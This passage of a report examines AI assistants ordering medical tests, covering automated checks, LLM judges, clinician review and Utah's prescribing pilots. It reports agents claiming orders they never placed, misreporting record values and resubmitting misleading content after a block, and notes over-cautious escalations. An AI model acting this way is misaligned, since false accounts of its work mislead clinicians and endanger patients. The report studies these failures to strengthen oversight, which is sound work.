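Phrases such as "you're all set" would be misleading here. Callers in the VAmoS Energy tests were often satisfied with results that were wrong, so a patient's satisfaction isn't evidence of understanding. The clinic should promise a reply time only if it can meet it. When Jo calls back to ask about the test, the assistant should look up the request's current status instead of relying on the earlier conversation. If the request expires, the clinic should tell Jo, who may otherwise wait for weeks.

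### Refusing a request

A bare "I can't help with that" doesn't help the patient work out what to try next. Cho and Rader, whose research Bickmore and colleagues summarise, found that 40% of Google Home's responses were of this kind. Users learned nothing from them that they could use in another attempt. Responses that were merely related to the question kept the conversation going more often. Bohus and Rudnicky found that a room-booking system recovered best from failures to understand when it moved on to another part of the task or told users what they could say.

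These studies concern misunderstandings, but the same approach should work when the assistant refuses a request because it lacks authority. If Jo asks for a genetic test, the assistant could explain that it hasn't ordered the test, give the reason, and offer next steps: "I can't order that test, because a doctor needs to discuss it with you first. I can book a phone appointment or put you through to reception. Which would you prefer?"

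When the assistant refuses a request, its explanation shouldn't reveal private information. If a daughter without permission asks for a test for her mother, the assistant can say, "I can't request tests for somebody else from this account, but reception can explain how to get access." It shouldn't say that her mother had the same test last week. After a technical failure, the assistant shouldn't promise to keep the request unless the software has saved it.

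### Urgent symptoms

If someone says, "I need a COVID test, I can hardly breathe," the assistant should direct them to help instead of reading back the appointment. It should look for urgent symptoms throughout the conversation, including while it waits for a confirmation. For a caller in the United States, it could say, "Trouble breathing can be an emergency. Call 911 now." It should then immediately offer to connect the call or bring in a nurse, if it can.

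For a less clear remark, such as "I'm a bit out of breath", the assistant can ask one question, "Are you struggling to breathe right now?" If the patient doesn't answer, the assistant should bring in a person, because the patient may be in danger. When the assistant is confirming a medical order, however, silence should stop the order.

A general warning isn't a good substitute. Even after the disclaimer in the 2021 experiment, participants said they would contact a health professional in only 30% of trials. Those trials involved medication questions, not emergencies, but the results suggest that many people won't act on vague advice to seek help. The software can keep the test request so the patient doesn't have to start again, but staff should see the reported symptom before they treat the request as routine.

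### Approving in advance

Users can avoid repeated questions by giving a standing approval. With Amazon's Auto-Buy, for example, a customer can tell Alexa for Shopping, "Buy these headphones when they're 30% off." According to Amazon's October 2026 description, the software checks the price regularly and can complete the purchase with the customer's default payment method.

Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* describes a test of the feature in Rufus, the assistant that Alexa for Shopping replaced. The shopper had to confirm the price details by ticking a box labelled "Auto Buy", and had 24 hours to cancel before the item shipped. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* also describes Scheduled Actions, which can put items in a cart for the customer to review before paying.

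The case for Auto-Buy is that customers make one careful decision, with the product and price on a screen, instead of answering repeated prompts that people tend to approve by reflex. Techlicious acknowledges that customers have to trust Amazon to charge their cards automatically, but notes that they set the price and can cancel.

The main objection is that circumstances change. By the time the price falls, the customer may have bought the headphones elsewhere or need the money for something else. The 24 hours to cancel help only if the customer notices the purchase in time.

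Seymour and colleagues' experts disagreed similarly about letting users set general rules for sharing data. One thought such rules would greatly reduce consent fatigue. Another objected that "you can't just collect blanket consent", because consent has to be linked to a purpose. Auto-Buy largely avoids this objection, since the customer approves a particular product at a particular price. A third expert wanted a quick notification whenever a rule took effect, which would be just as useful for purchases.

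Suppose Jo's doctor wants a cholesterol test every three months. The doctor's standing approval could authorize the tests, but the clinic would still need Jo's agreement to each appointment. Jo could agree to a year of appointments in advance, with a notice a week before each one and an easy way to cancel. Jo would have to cancel before the appointment, because nobody can undo a blood test. For a test with more serious implications, such as an HIV or genetic test, the clinic should ask every time.

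Scheduled Actions are probably a better model than Auto-Buy even for the cholesterol test. The software could prepare the request and ask, "Your next cholesterol test is due. Would you like Friday the thirtieth at half past eight, at Mill Road?" Answering once every three months would take Jo little effort, and it could prevent a repeat if the hospital had done the same test the week before.

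## Automated checks before an order is placed

Once Jo has confirmed the cholesterol test, the assistant can prepare a draft order, which has no effect until an authorised person signs it. Before that person sees it, software can compare the order with the patient's record, using fixed rules, a second language model that reviews the first one's work, or both. In one experiment, the combination caught 97% of the errors a researcher had planted in finished work. In another, it prevented only about a third of agents' own serious errors.

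The main evidence comes from three simulation studies, on planted errors, radiology records and long physician tasks. None used speech, so they don't cover misheard requests.

### How well agents place orders

Models' accuracy on medical record tasks depends on the length of the task. MedAgentBench consists of 300 tasks written by clinicians, mostly single steps such as looking up a result or placing one order. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports that a model trained for healthcare completed 94.0% of them, and the best general model in its comparison completed 93.7%. Before that training, the healthcare model often chose the right action but sent an order with a missing field or a wrong code. The record system rejected these orders, which made the errors visible.

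Models can hardly place some kinds of order at all, which the average score doesn't show. *World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (2026) tested six models on an extended version of the benchmark. Five got all 14 orders for intravenous magnesium wrong, apparently because these orders require exact knowledge of the format. A clinic should therefore test every kind of order it plans to offer.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) sets much harder tasks, adapted from 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. The agent has to search the record, decide what to do, place orders and write a note, using 27 tool calls on average. The test system saves the orders, and code then checks whether they exist and have the right details. An agent completes a task only if it passes every check. In May 2026 the best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of tasks on a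 single attempt and 28% on all three attempts. By November, *InclusionMed* (2026), which compared 22 models, reported 62% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 61% for Claude Opus 5.5.

This all-or-nothing score makes agents look worse at placing orders than they are. The ten highest-ranked models in *InclusionMed* failed between 10.7% and 26.8% of checks on orders and other actions, with a median of 17.4%. Liu and colleagues examined such failures in two models and found that the agent had usually written the correct order in its note but never created it. In one of their published sample tasks, the agent has to refer a patient with a hormone deficiency and unstable blood pressure to a cardiologist. The agent fails that check if the referral isn't in the record, even if its written plan is sensible.

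The gate checks only orders that the agent creates. To catch missing orders, the software should also compare the orders in the record with the agent's note and with what the assistant told the patient.

*PatientAgentBench* (2026) found that the most common shortcoming of patient-facing agents was completing a request with the wrong details. For example, a scheduling tool returned the closest free appointment, and the agent confirmed it without checking it against the time the patient had asked for.

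### What fixed rules can check

| Check | What the software compares | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right patient | The record number in the order and the one for this conversation | The assistant opened the wrong record at the start |
| Valid test code | The code in the order and the laboratory's catalogue | The code is valid but belongs to a different test |
| Earlier result | The record and a list of results the order depends on | The result is too old to be useful |
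| No duplicate | The order and the patient's recent orders | Another clinic ordered the same test |
| Dose, unit and range | The order and the limits for that drug or measurement | The dose is wrong but within the limits |

Some of these checks matter more for drugs than for Jo's cholesterol test. For instance, an agent should look up a patient's potassium level before ordering potassium, because too much can stop the heart.

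Rules are fast and consistent, but they catch only the problems someone foresaw. A second language model can compare the request, the order and the record without a separate rule for every test, though it is slower and less consistent.

Checks can also help an agent finish its work. In *MedHarnessBench*, Tang and Wang (2026) ran eight agents inside software that tracked their progress, checked their authorisation and verified that their changes had taken effect. On the PhysicianBench tasks, the estimated chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts rose for seven of the eight. GPT-5.5's rose from 38% to 45%. The gain is modest, and the measure is lenient because a clinic needs the first attempt to be right. The software also helped agents find evidence and recover from errors, so the checks account for only part of the gain.

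### Planting errors to test the checkers

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in correct work to find out which errors each method catches. The study started with 193 runs on MedAgentBench and 15 added medication tasks. A run is the complete log of one attempt, including the agent's tool calls, the record system's responses and the final answer. Two open-weight models, which anyone can download, produced 137 of the runs, and scripts produced the rest. Every run had passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter set of rules.

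Ghafouri then made 416 faulty copies, each with a single error of one of eight types. Six open-weight models read each run separately and judged whether it contained an error.

A judge that flagged every run would catch every error, so the detection rate alone means little. Ghafouri therefore compared each faulty run with the correct run it came from, using a measure called paired discrimination:

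Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

Here n is the number of pairs, b₁₀ is the number in which the judge flags only the faulty run, and b₀₁ is the number in which it flags only the correct one. Δ is 0 for a judge that flags every run. If a judge flags only the faulty run in 80 of 100 pairs and only the correct run in 5, Δ is 0.75, which was also the judges' average when they could read the full run.

The table shows the share of planted errors that each method detected. The last column counts an error as detected if most of the six judges flagged it.

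| Planted error | Faulty runs | Rules | Average judge | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Decision to order contradicts a laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Required laboratory result never looked up | 38 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Value from the record misreported | 60 | 70% | 49% | 35% |
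| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Valid code for the wrong test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 71% | 84% | 87% |

The rules and the judges have different weaknesses, so they work well together. The rules, a majority of the judges, or both caught 97% of the errors. The dozen or so that both missed must all be misreported values, because for every other type of error, at least one of the two methods caught every case.

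The rules' scores should be interpreted with caution. The rules missed every wrong code because none compared the code with the request, though a clinic could add such a check for the tests it offers. They scored perfectly elsewhere, but they were written for ten kinds of task with known correct answers. Because every correct run had already passed the rules, the experiment can't show how often they would block legitimate orders.

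The benchmark's grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a required laboratory result, because the final order was correct. A clinic that tested an assistant only on its final orders would also miss these omissions.

### What a judge needs to see

When the judges saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and couldn't tell them from the faulty ones (Δ was about zero). Many errors, such as skipping a laboratory result, don't change the final answer. Showing the judges the tool calls helped, and adding the record system's responses raised Δ by a further 0.39. For misreported values, the responses raised Δ by 0.64, because a judge needs them to check the value.

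Adding the agent's reasoning didn't improve the overall result, and it lowered Δ for misreported values by 0.18. This supports Anthropic's decision to withhold its coding assistant's explanations from the classifier that checks the assistant's actions.

Ghafouri reviewed 40 mistaken "safe" verdicts on misreported values, and in nine the judge had written that the value contradicted the record. In a medical order, such an error could lead a clinician to approve a potassium supplement after reading "potassium 3.1" when the record has 4.1. The simplest remedy is probably to have ordinary code copy such values from the record onto the approval screen, so that the model never retypes them.

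Medical training didn't make a judge safer. MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained on medical material, failed to flag four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine. A fixed dose limit would also catch these overdoses. Combining all six judges helped little, raising Δ from 0.81 for the best single judge to about 0.85, because they tended to miss the same errors.

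### When most warnings are false

Half or more of the runs in such an experiment are faulty, but most real orders are presumably correct. Even a small false alarm rate then produces many false warnings. The share of warnings that are real is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of orders that are faulty, s is the share of faulty orders that the judge flags, and f is the share of correct orders that it flags by mistake.

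Gemma 3 27B, one of the two best judges, flagged 85% of faulty runs. Its false alarm rate, which Ghafouri rounds to 3%, was probably five of the 193 correct runs, or 2.6%, since that figure reproduces the published results. If 1% of orders are faulty, the calculation is

(0.01 × 0.85) / (0.01 × 0.85 + 0.99 × 0.026) = 0.0085 / 0.0342 ≈ 25%

If 5% are faulty, it is

(0.05 × 0.85) / (0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.026) = 0.0425 / 0.0672 ≈ 63%

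For 10,000 orders, this works out as follows. The first row extends the calculation to a much more reliable agent.

| Faulty orders | Errors caught | Errors missed | False warnings | Warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 8 or 9 | 1 or 2 | 260 | 3% |
| 100 (1%) | 85 | 15 | 257 | 25% |
| 500 (5%) | 425 | 75 | 247 | 63% |

The judge is equally accurate in all three rows. As agents improve, a larger share of its warnings will be false, and staff may start to ignore them.

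Still, warnings that are right 25% of the time can help a clinician decide which orders to check. At an error rate of 1%, a clinician who examined the 342 flagged orders closely would find 85 of the 100 errors. A warning would be a poor reason to refuse an order automatically, because three out of four refusals would be wrong. The other 15 faulty orders would get through without a warning, so an unflagged order is not necessarily safe.

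### Agents' own errors in radiology

Planted errors may be easier to catch than the ones agents make themselves. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) studies agents' own errors at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The agents wrote summaries of who had been told about a finding, drafts for cancer case meetings, and updates on follow-up scans. They didn't order tests, but they had to read a patient's documents and then change the record, as an ordering assistant would.

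Three radiologists reviewed 48 invented cases, 43 of which also had a version containing a misleading document. In October 2026, six agents worked through all 91 versions under three sets of safeguards, for a total of 1,638 episodes. The safeguards were permissions only, permissions with 11 added rules, and the same rules plus a second language model as checker. The rules tested, for example, whether a cited report was current and concerned the right examination. If a check blocked an action, the agent received the reason and could revise the action twice.

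A high-severity error was one that could immediately affect a patient's care, such as recording a treatable finding on the wrong side of the body.

| Safeguards | Episodes with a high-severity error | Blocked actions | Blocks that were unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | – | – |
| Permissions and rules | 16.7% | 196 | 64% |
| Permissions, rules and model checker | 13.2% | 595 | 68% |

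The drop from the rules alone could be due to chance, but the full reduction of 6.2 percentage points is unlikely to be (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5). The "permissions only" setup already checked that an action concerned a single patient, used valid terms and didn't take effect twice, so the study measures only what more elaborate rules add to these basic checks.

The choice of agent mattered more than the safeguards. With permissions only, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made a high-severity error in 7.3% of episodes and GLM-5.3 in 27.1%. (A Claude model had helped draft the cases, which may have given Claude an advantage.)

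In one episode, a CT scan showed an unexpected blood clot in a patient's lung, and there was no record that anybody had told the treating doctor. An X-ray report from the day before included a note that staff had passed on a different finding by phone. GLM-5.3 copied that note into the CT summary, which could have led readers to think the doctor already knew the CT results. A rule blocked the entry because the X-ray report belonged to another examination. GLM-5.3 then removed the note and asked for somebody to report the clot in person.

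About two-thirds of the blocks stopped an action that would have caused no violation. Half of the rules' unnecessary blocks came from a single rule that rejected any claim about status for which nobody had written a check. Denying unfamiliar actions by default is safer for medical orders, but it leads to unnecessary blocks like these. The agents could revise and try again, so their success rate didn't measurably fall. If the software had sent every block to a person, staff would have handled 404 unnecessary ones.

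A high-severity error remained in 41 of the 170 episodes with at least one justified block. Sometimes the agent deleted only the claim that the rule had rejected and resubmitted the rest of the misleading content.

#### Plausible but wrong documents

The misleading documents contained believable mistakes, such as a transfer letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side, but no hidden instructions. With permissions only, these documents raised the rate of high-severity errors from 14.9% to 25.0%. With both kinds of check in place, the rate was still 17.4%.

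Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of these episodes, and did so equally often whether or not an error followed. They cited it as the source for 58% of the wrong statements they wrote. They had generally read the document and believed it, so making them read more would probably not have helped.

Eminovic and colleagues also tried a stronger checker, replacing the small model with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the agents. The error rate still didn't fall, although the new checker blocked about half as many actions.

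The kind of error probably explains much of the gap between the two experiments. Ghafouri's planted errors contradicted the task or the record, so a checker could find them. In the radiology cases, a document in the record often supported the error. A rule can confirm that a letter exists, is current and concerns the right patient, but not that it names the correct side of the body.

### Errors left for a person

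Software can flag that two documents conflict, but a person must decide which is right, perhaps by calling the other hospital. Eminovic and colleagues recommend flagging such conflicts and having a person confirm a task before the agent closes it. More than half of the high-severity violations in their study arose when the agent reported that it had finished.

Clinical judgement was the largest category of failure in *InclusionMed*'s results on PhysicianBench, accounting for 469 of the 912 checks that the ten best-ranked models failed. A request for a cholesterol test may have the right patient, a valid code and no duplicate, and still be pointless because the result wouldn't change the patient's treatment.

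A misheard request is even harder to catch. Ghafouri's judges caught nearly all the wrong codes because they could compare each order with a correct written task. A voice assistant has only a transcript, and the order will match it even if the speech recogniser got the name of the test wrong. Jo might notice the error during the read-back. If not, a clinician has to notice that the test doesn't fit the reason Jo gave. The approval screen should therefore show that reason and offer the recording, as well as noting that the order passed its checks.

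## Review by a clinician

Jo Smith has confirmed the cholesterol test, and the software has checked it. An authorised person must then decide whether it should go ahead, unless Jo is allowed to order the test alone or a doctor approved it in advance. But clinicians miss many errors in work that software has prepared for them, and reviewing every request carefully takes hours a day.

### From the patient's request to a signed order

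Relatient sells clinics a phone assistant that covers the first part of this path. It identifies what a caller wants, summarizes the request and adds a task to the clinic's EHR work queue, according to Pennic's *Relatient Launches Clinical Request Automation Capability for Dash Voice AI Platform* (2026). Each clinic sets its own routing rules, so billing questions can go to one team and surgical questions to another.

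With a task like this, a clinician or nurse still has to write the order. An assistant that also drafts the order saves that step, but the draft looks finished and needs only the clinician's signature. The queue entry should therefore make the draft easy to question. Besides the order, Jo's reason and the automated check results, it could show whether Jo or somebody else made the request, Jo's last cholesterol result and its date, and any drugs Jo takes that affect cholesterol.

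The clinician can sign the order, change it, refuse it or send Jo a question. If the clinician adds a blood sugar test, Jo hasn't agreed to that test and may have to pay for it, so the assistant should ask Jo before the laboratory receives the order. If the clinician only corrects the laboratory's code for the same test, the assistant doesn't need to ask again.

If the clinician refuses, Jo needs to know why. The clinician should write or choose the reason, because a language model asked to explain the decision might invent one. A reason such as "Your result in March was normal, and Dr Patel suggests repeating the test next year" is short enough to read out over the phone.

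Somebody also has to be responsible for the queue. If requests go only to Jo's own doctor and the doctor is on holiday, they may expire before anybody opens them. A clinic can avoid this by passing a request to a colleague after a set time. It should also sort the queue by urgency, so that a routine cholesterol test doesn't delay a request from somebody with symptoms.

### Proposals, drafts and active orders

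FHIR stores a test order as a "ServiceRequest", which has separate fields for intent and status. The intent shows how much authority the request carries. A "proposal" is a suggestion that doesn't authorise anyone to act, while an "order" does. The status shows what stage the request has reached. A "draft" isn't ready to act on, and an "active" request is in force.

| Event | Intent | Status | May the laboratory act? |
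|---|---|---|---|
| Jo confirms the request | Proposal | Active | No |
| The software prepares an order for signature | Order | Draft | No |
| The clinician signs | Order | Active | Yes |
| The laboratory reports the result | Order | Completed | It already has |
| The clinician refuses | Proposal | Revoked | No |

A proposal, as in the first row, can be active because the suggestion is still open. A laboratory program that checked only the status would therefore run a test that nobody had authorised. The program has to check that the request is both an order and active.

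Under FHIR's rules, software should create a new order and link it to the proposal through the "basedOn" field, rather than turn the proposal into an order by editing its intent. This preserves both what Jo asked for and what the clinician ordered, in case Jo later asks why they differ. The queue entry can be a "Task", which points to the order and records who is responsible for reviewing it.

These labels don't restrict anyone by themselves, so the clinic should let the assistant's account create only proposals and drafts, and reserve active orders for authorised people's accounts.

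### When the clinician speaks the order

When a doctor says "order a cholesterol test", a draft order gives them a chance to catch a misheard word or notice that the previous patient's record is open. This check is useful even though the doctor is usually authorised to order the test.

Vanderbilt Health describes early tests of the "Hey Epic!" assistant in outpatient clinics, where emergencies are less common than on hospital wards. The researchers checked whether the assistant passed on instructions accurately and how well doctors tolerated repeating them. Yaa Kumah-Crystal, who led the work, expected the biggest problem to be getting clinicians to accept the assistant. In a related pilot, 20 professionals from 13 specialties tried speech software for clinical notes, and Kumah-Crystal wondered whether they would want to sign the notes it wrote.

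Newer products do more with each instruction. Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, announced in 2025, can pick out orders from a conversation between doctor and patient. Heidi II, released in October 2026, accepts an instruction in plain language, plans the steps, works across the clinic's calendar, EHR and email, and returns drafts for the clinician to sign. According to *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks* (Pennic, 2026), Heidi II can also search a clinic's whole patient list and flag overdue laboratory tests, and a clinician can schedule such jobs.

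Drafts from a scheduled job are harder to review than a single spoken order. A doctor who has just ordered one test in front of the patient knows what the draft should say. A scheduled job could produce forty drafts overnight for patients the doctor hasn't seen in months. The doctor gave the original instruction but knows no more about each draft than about a request that came in by phone, so a clinic should put scheduled drafts and phone requests in the same review queue.

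### Four levels of oversight

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) classifies medical language models by how much they may do. At level 0 a model gives general information, at level 1 it reorganises records, at level 2 it makes recommendations, and at level 3 it acts under supervision. The paper's example of level 3 is an assistant that collects earlier results, drafts an order and queues it for sign-off. So even at the highest level, a person is expected to review each action.

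Clinics can also use lighter supervision, which in practice means choosing among four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What happens to Jo's request | When a clinician could notice an error |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every order | A clinician signs before the laboratory receives it | Before the order |
| Approval by protocol | The software sends it if it meets conditions that a clinician set in advance | Before the order, but only if the request falls outside the protocol |
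| Review afterwards | The software sends it, and a clinician reads it soon after | After the order |
| Sampling | The software sends it, and a clinician reads some of the orders | After the order, if at all |

A protocol is a standing approval that covers many patients. It works only if software can check its conditions. "Over 40, with no cholesterol test in the past year" is a suitable condition, but "if clinically appropriate" leaves the clinician's decision to the software.

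Reviewing an order after it is placed suits tests better than prescriptions. If Jo's blood test is next week, a clinician who reads the order tomorrow morning can still cancel it in time. But a patient may collect a prescription within an hour and take the first dose that evening, before the clinician reads the order.

### Utah's pilots

Utah is trying several of these arrangements, one after another, with real patients. The pilots concern prescriptions, not tests, but they show in unusual detail how a government decides that software needs less supervision. State law lets the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the relevant profession's regulator jointly relax particular rules for a limited time. State and federal law would not otherwise let software handle prescriptions, but the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the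 Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

#### New prescriptions for acne

Nolla Health's pilot began in October 2026. Its app photographs the patient's face, asks about medical history and calculates a severity score. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the app can prescribe only creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne.

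*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes physician oversight that loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews the software's decisions afterwards for the next 400. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

The state's description is stricter in some respects. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* covers Nolla together with other pilots that start new treatment. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. To reach the next stage, a company must show at least 95% agreement between the software and the physicians over hundreds of cases, with no missed "hard stops". Hard stops are conditions, such as pregnancy, severe acne or an age under 18, that require the software to block a request or hand it over. Physicians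 then review decisions every week, and in the last stage they check at least 10% every month.

The two accounts differ on how many physicians approve each prescription and how often they sample. The signed contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), binds Nolla to its attached safety protocol, so that protocol should settle both points.

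After a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical failure, Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having physicians review every prescription. A clinic that relaxes its review of test orders should also plan for a return to full review, including finding staff who could take on the extra reviews at short notice.

A hundred patients isn't many for judging safety. If physicians find no serious errors in n cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That is 3% after 100 cases and 0.6% after 500. The calculation assumes that the physicians notice every serious error.

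Sampling has a similar weakness. If a software update causes errors in 1% of prescriptions and physicians check 100 a month, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that a month's sample contains no errors. Physicians would probably discover the problem within a few months, but patients would have been using the wrong treatment in the meantime.

#### Prescription renewals

The first results come from an earlier pilot by Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions already written by a clinician. The pilot covers about 190 drugs for chronic conditions and no controlled substances. According to Healthesystems, the original plan was for physicians to review renewals for the first 250 patients before the renewals reached a pharmacy, then review the next 1,000 afterwards.

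Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, when physicians still reviewed every request. Of every 100 requests, the software recommended renewing 72 and escalated the other 28 to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with about 66 of the 72 recommendations. According to TechTarget, they wanted more information for the other six or so, such as laboratory results to confirm that the renewal was sensible. They considered about 19 of the 28 escalations appropriate and nine too cautious. The state commented that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

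The physicians' agreement rate was therefore 91%. A second physician reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information, and disagreed with the first in most of them. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises the rate to 97%. But nobody reviewed the approved renewals a second time, so the second review could only raise the rate. If Doctronic had to meet the 95% standard for new prescriptions, only the 97% rate would pass.

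Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered, so they couldn't easily notice a question it had failed to ask. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addresses this problem by considering whether the software should need access to the patient's existing health record.

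After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* notes that the risk from disagreements between the software and physicians ranged from none to "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state didn't yet have good evidence of benefits because it had left most measurements of them until later stages.

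The rules for moving to the second stage have since become stricter. Originally, the whole pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions, an average of little more than one per drug. Now each group of medications needs 250 prescriptions of its own and the state's approval before it can advance. The same rule would make sense for each kind of medical test.

It is less clear how many prescriptions clinicians will review in the second stage. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes clinicians reviewing prescriptions soon after the software issues them, with random sampling only in the third stage, which suggests that they review every prescription in the second. Fierce Healthcare, however, reports that Doctronic will check 10% in that stage.

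### How well clinicians catch errors

All of this assumes that a clinician who reviews a faulty order will notice the fault. Researchers have tested this assumption for orders placed for the wrong patient, for warnings in ordering software, and for suggestions from AI.

#### Orders for the wrong patient

The most useful evidence on the design of an approval screen comes from a randomised trial at a New York hospital system. In *Understanding and Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) divided 4,028 clinicians into three groups. One group placed orders as usual. Another saw the patient's details and had to click once to confirm them. The third had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before ordering.

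The researchers counted cases in which a clinician placed an order, cancelled it within ten minutes, and soon placed the same order for a different patient. When they phoned clinicians about such cases, about three-quarters were real wrong-patient errors. The single click reduced the odds of such a case by 16%, and typing in the details by 40%.

For a review queue, this suggests having the clinician type something that requires looking at the patient's details, at least for orders where a mix-up would be serious. Typing takes a few seconds longer than clicking. The trial measured only errors that clinicians noticed and corrected themselves, so it can't show how many they missed. Its participants also chose the patient themselves, whereas a reviewer checks a choice the assistant has already made.

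In a later study in emergency departments, Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015) had clinicians confirm the patient's identity in a window that stayed open for at least two and a half seconds. Errors fell by about 30% at first and were still about a quarter lower two years later, so clinicians hadn't stopped paying attention altogether. The study compared errors before and after the window was introduced, so other changes in the hospitals might have contributed to the drop.

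Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues (2019) tested a plausible safeguard, limiting clinicians to one open patient record at a time, and found that it made almost no difference to error rates. They randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians to a limit of either one record or four. The error rate was 90.7 per 100,000 ordering sessions with the one-record limit and 88.0 with the four-record limit. Clinicians allowed four records usually opened only one anyway, which may explain the result.

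#### Warnings that clinicians override

Ordering software has warned doctors about drug interactions and allergies for decades. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the early research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings.

Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) studied 157,483 warnings in outpatient care and found that clinicians overrode 53% of them. The researchers judged about half of a sample of these overrides to be appropriate. A high override rate may therefore reflect poor warnings as much as careless doctors, but clinicians also dismissed many warnings they should have followed.

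Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit.

#### Accepting wrong suggestions from AI

People tend to accept what a computer suggests even when they know enough to reject it, which is called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct answer 82% of the time when the rating was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were correct only 20% of the time when the rating was wrong.

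More recent experiments have used language models. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases along with a language model's advice. Half the doctors received advice with planted errors in three of the cases. This half scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, even though all 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI.

The closest parallel to a queue of drafted orders is a study by Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care doctors answered patients' messages in a simulated inbox, using replies that a language model had drafted. Four of the 18 drafts contained a planted error or a dangerous omission. Only one doctor addressed all four, and for each flawed draft, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent it unchanged.

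These were small simulations. Doctors may take more care with their own patients, or less on a busy day when no researcher is watching. Either way, the results cast doubt on using agreement rates to decide when to relax supervision. If Doctronic's physicians saw its recommendation before deciding, some of the 91% may reflect automation bias.

A clinic can measure how well review works. For some requests, it could show a second clinician only the patient's reason and record, and compare that clinician's decision with the assistant's. It could also add invented requests with known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, provided the software can never send those requests to a laboratory. Both methods take clinician time, but without them a clinic knows only how often its reviewers approve requests.

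### How many hours review takes

Suppose the assistant serves a group of clinics that receives 200 test requests a day, and a careful review takes two minutes. The reviewers need

200 × 2 / 60 = 6.7 hours a day

If the clinics can spare only six hours a day, reviewers get through 180 requests and leave 20, so 100 patients are waiting by the end of a five-day week. Spending 30 seconds on each request would cut the daily work to an hour and 40 minutes. Since most requests are fine, nobody would notice much difference on a typical day, and reviewers could get into the habit of signing requests without checking them carefully.

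The table compares the four arrangements over 100 working days. It assumes that 1% of the orders, or 200 in total, are wrong and that clinicians notice half of the errors they see. The protocol covers 60% of requests, and its conditions catch none of the errors.

| Arrangement | Clinician time per day | Errors stopped before the order | Errors found afterwards | Errors never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
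| Approval of every order | 6 h 40 min | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Approval by protocol | 2 h 40 min | 40 | 0 | 160 |
| Review afterwards | 6 h 40 min | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Sampling 10% | 40 min | 0 | 10 | 190 |

Reviewing every order afterwards takes as long as approving every order first, so it saves the patient's time but not the clinician's. Only protocols and sampling reduce the clinician's workload. The table slightly understates the benefit of protocols, because their conditions would catch some errors, such as repeat tests.

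Clinicians can also divide their time unevenly. If the automated checks flag seven of the 200 requests, a clinician could spend five minutes on each flagged request and one minute on each of the others, for a total of 3 hours and 48 minutes. Clinicians would examine the flagged requests more closely than before, but they would be more likely to miss an error in the others.

### The case for lighter review

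Delay can hurt patients. Medical Economics (2026) quotes the example of somebody who runs out of blood pressure pills, can't get an appointment for three weeks and skips doses, which raises the risk of a stroke or heart attack. Waiting a day for approval makes little difference to Jo's cholesterol test, but a patient with a sore throat who waits two days for a COVID-19 test may infect the whole household in that time.

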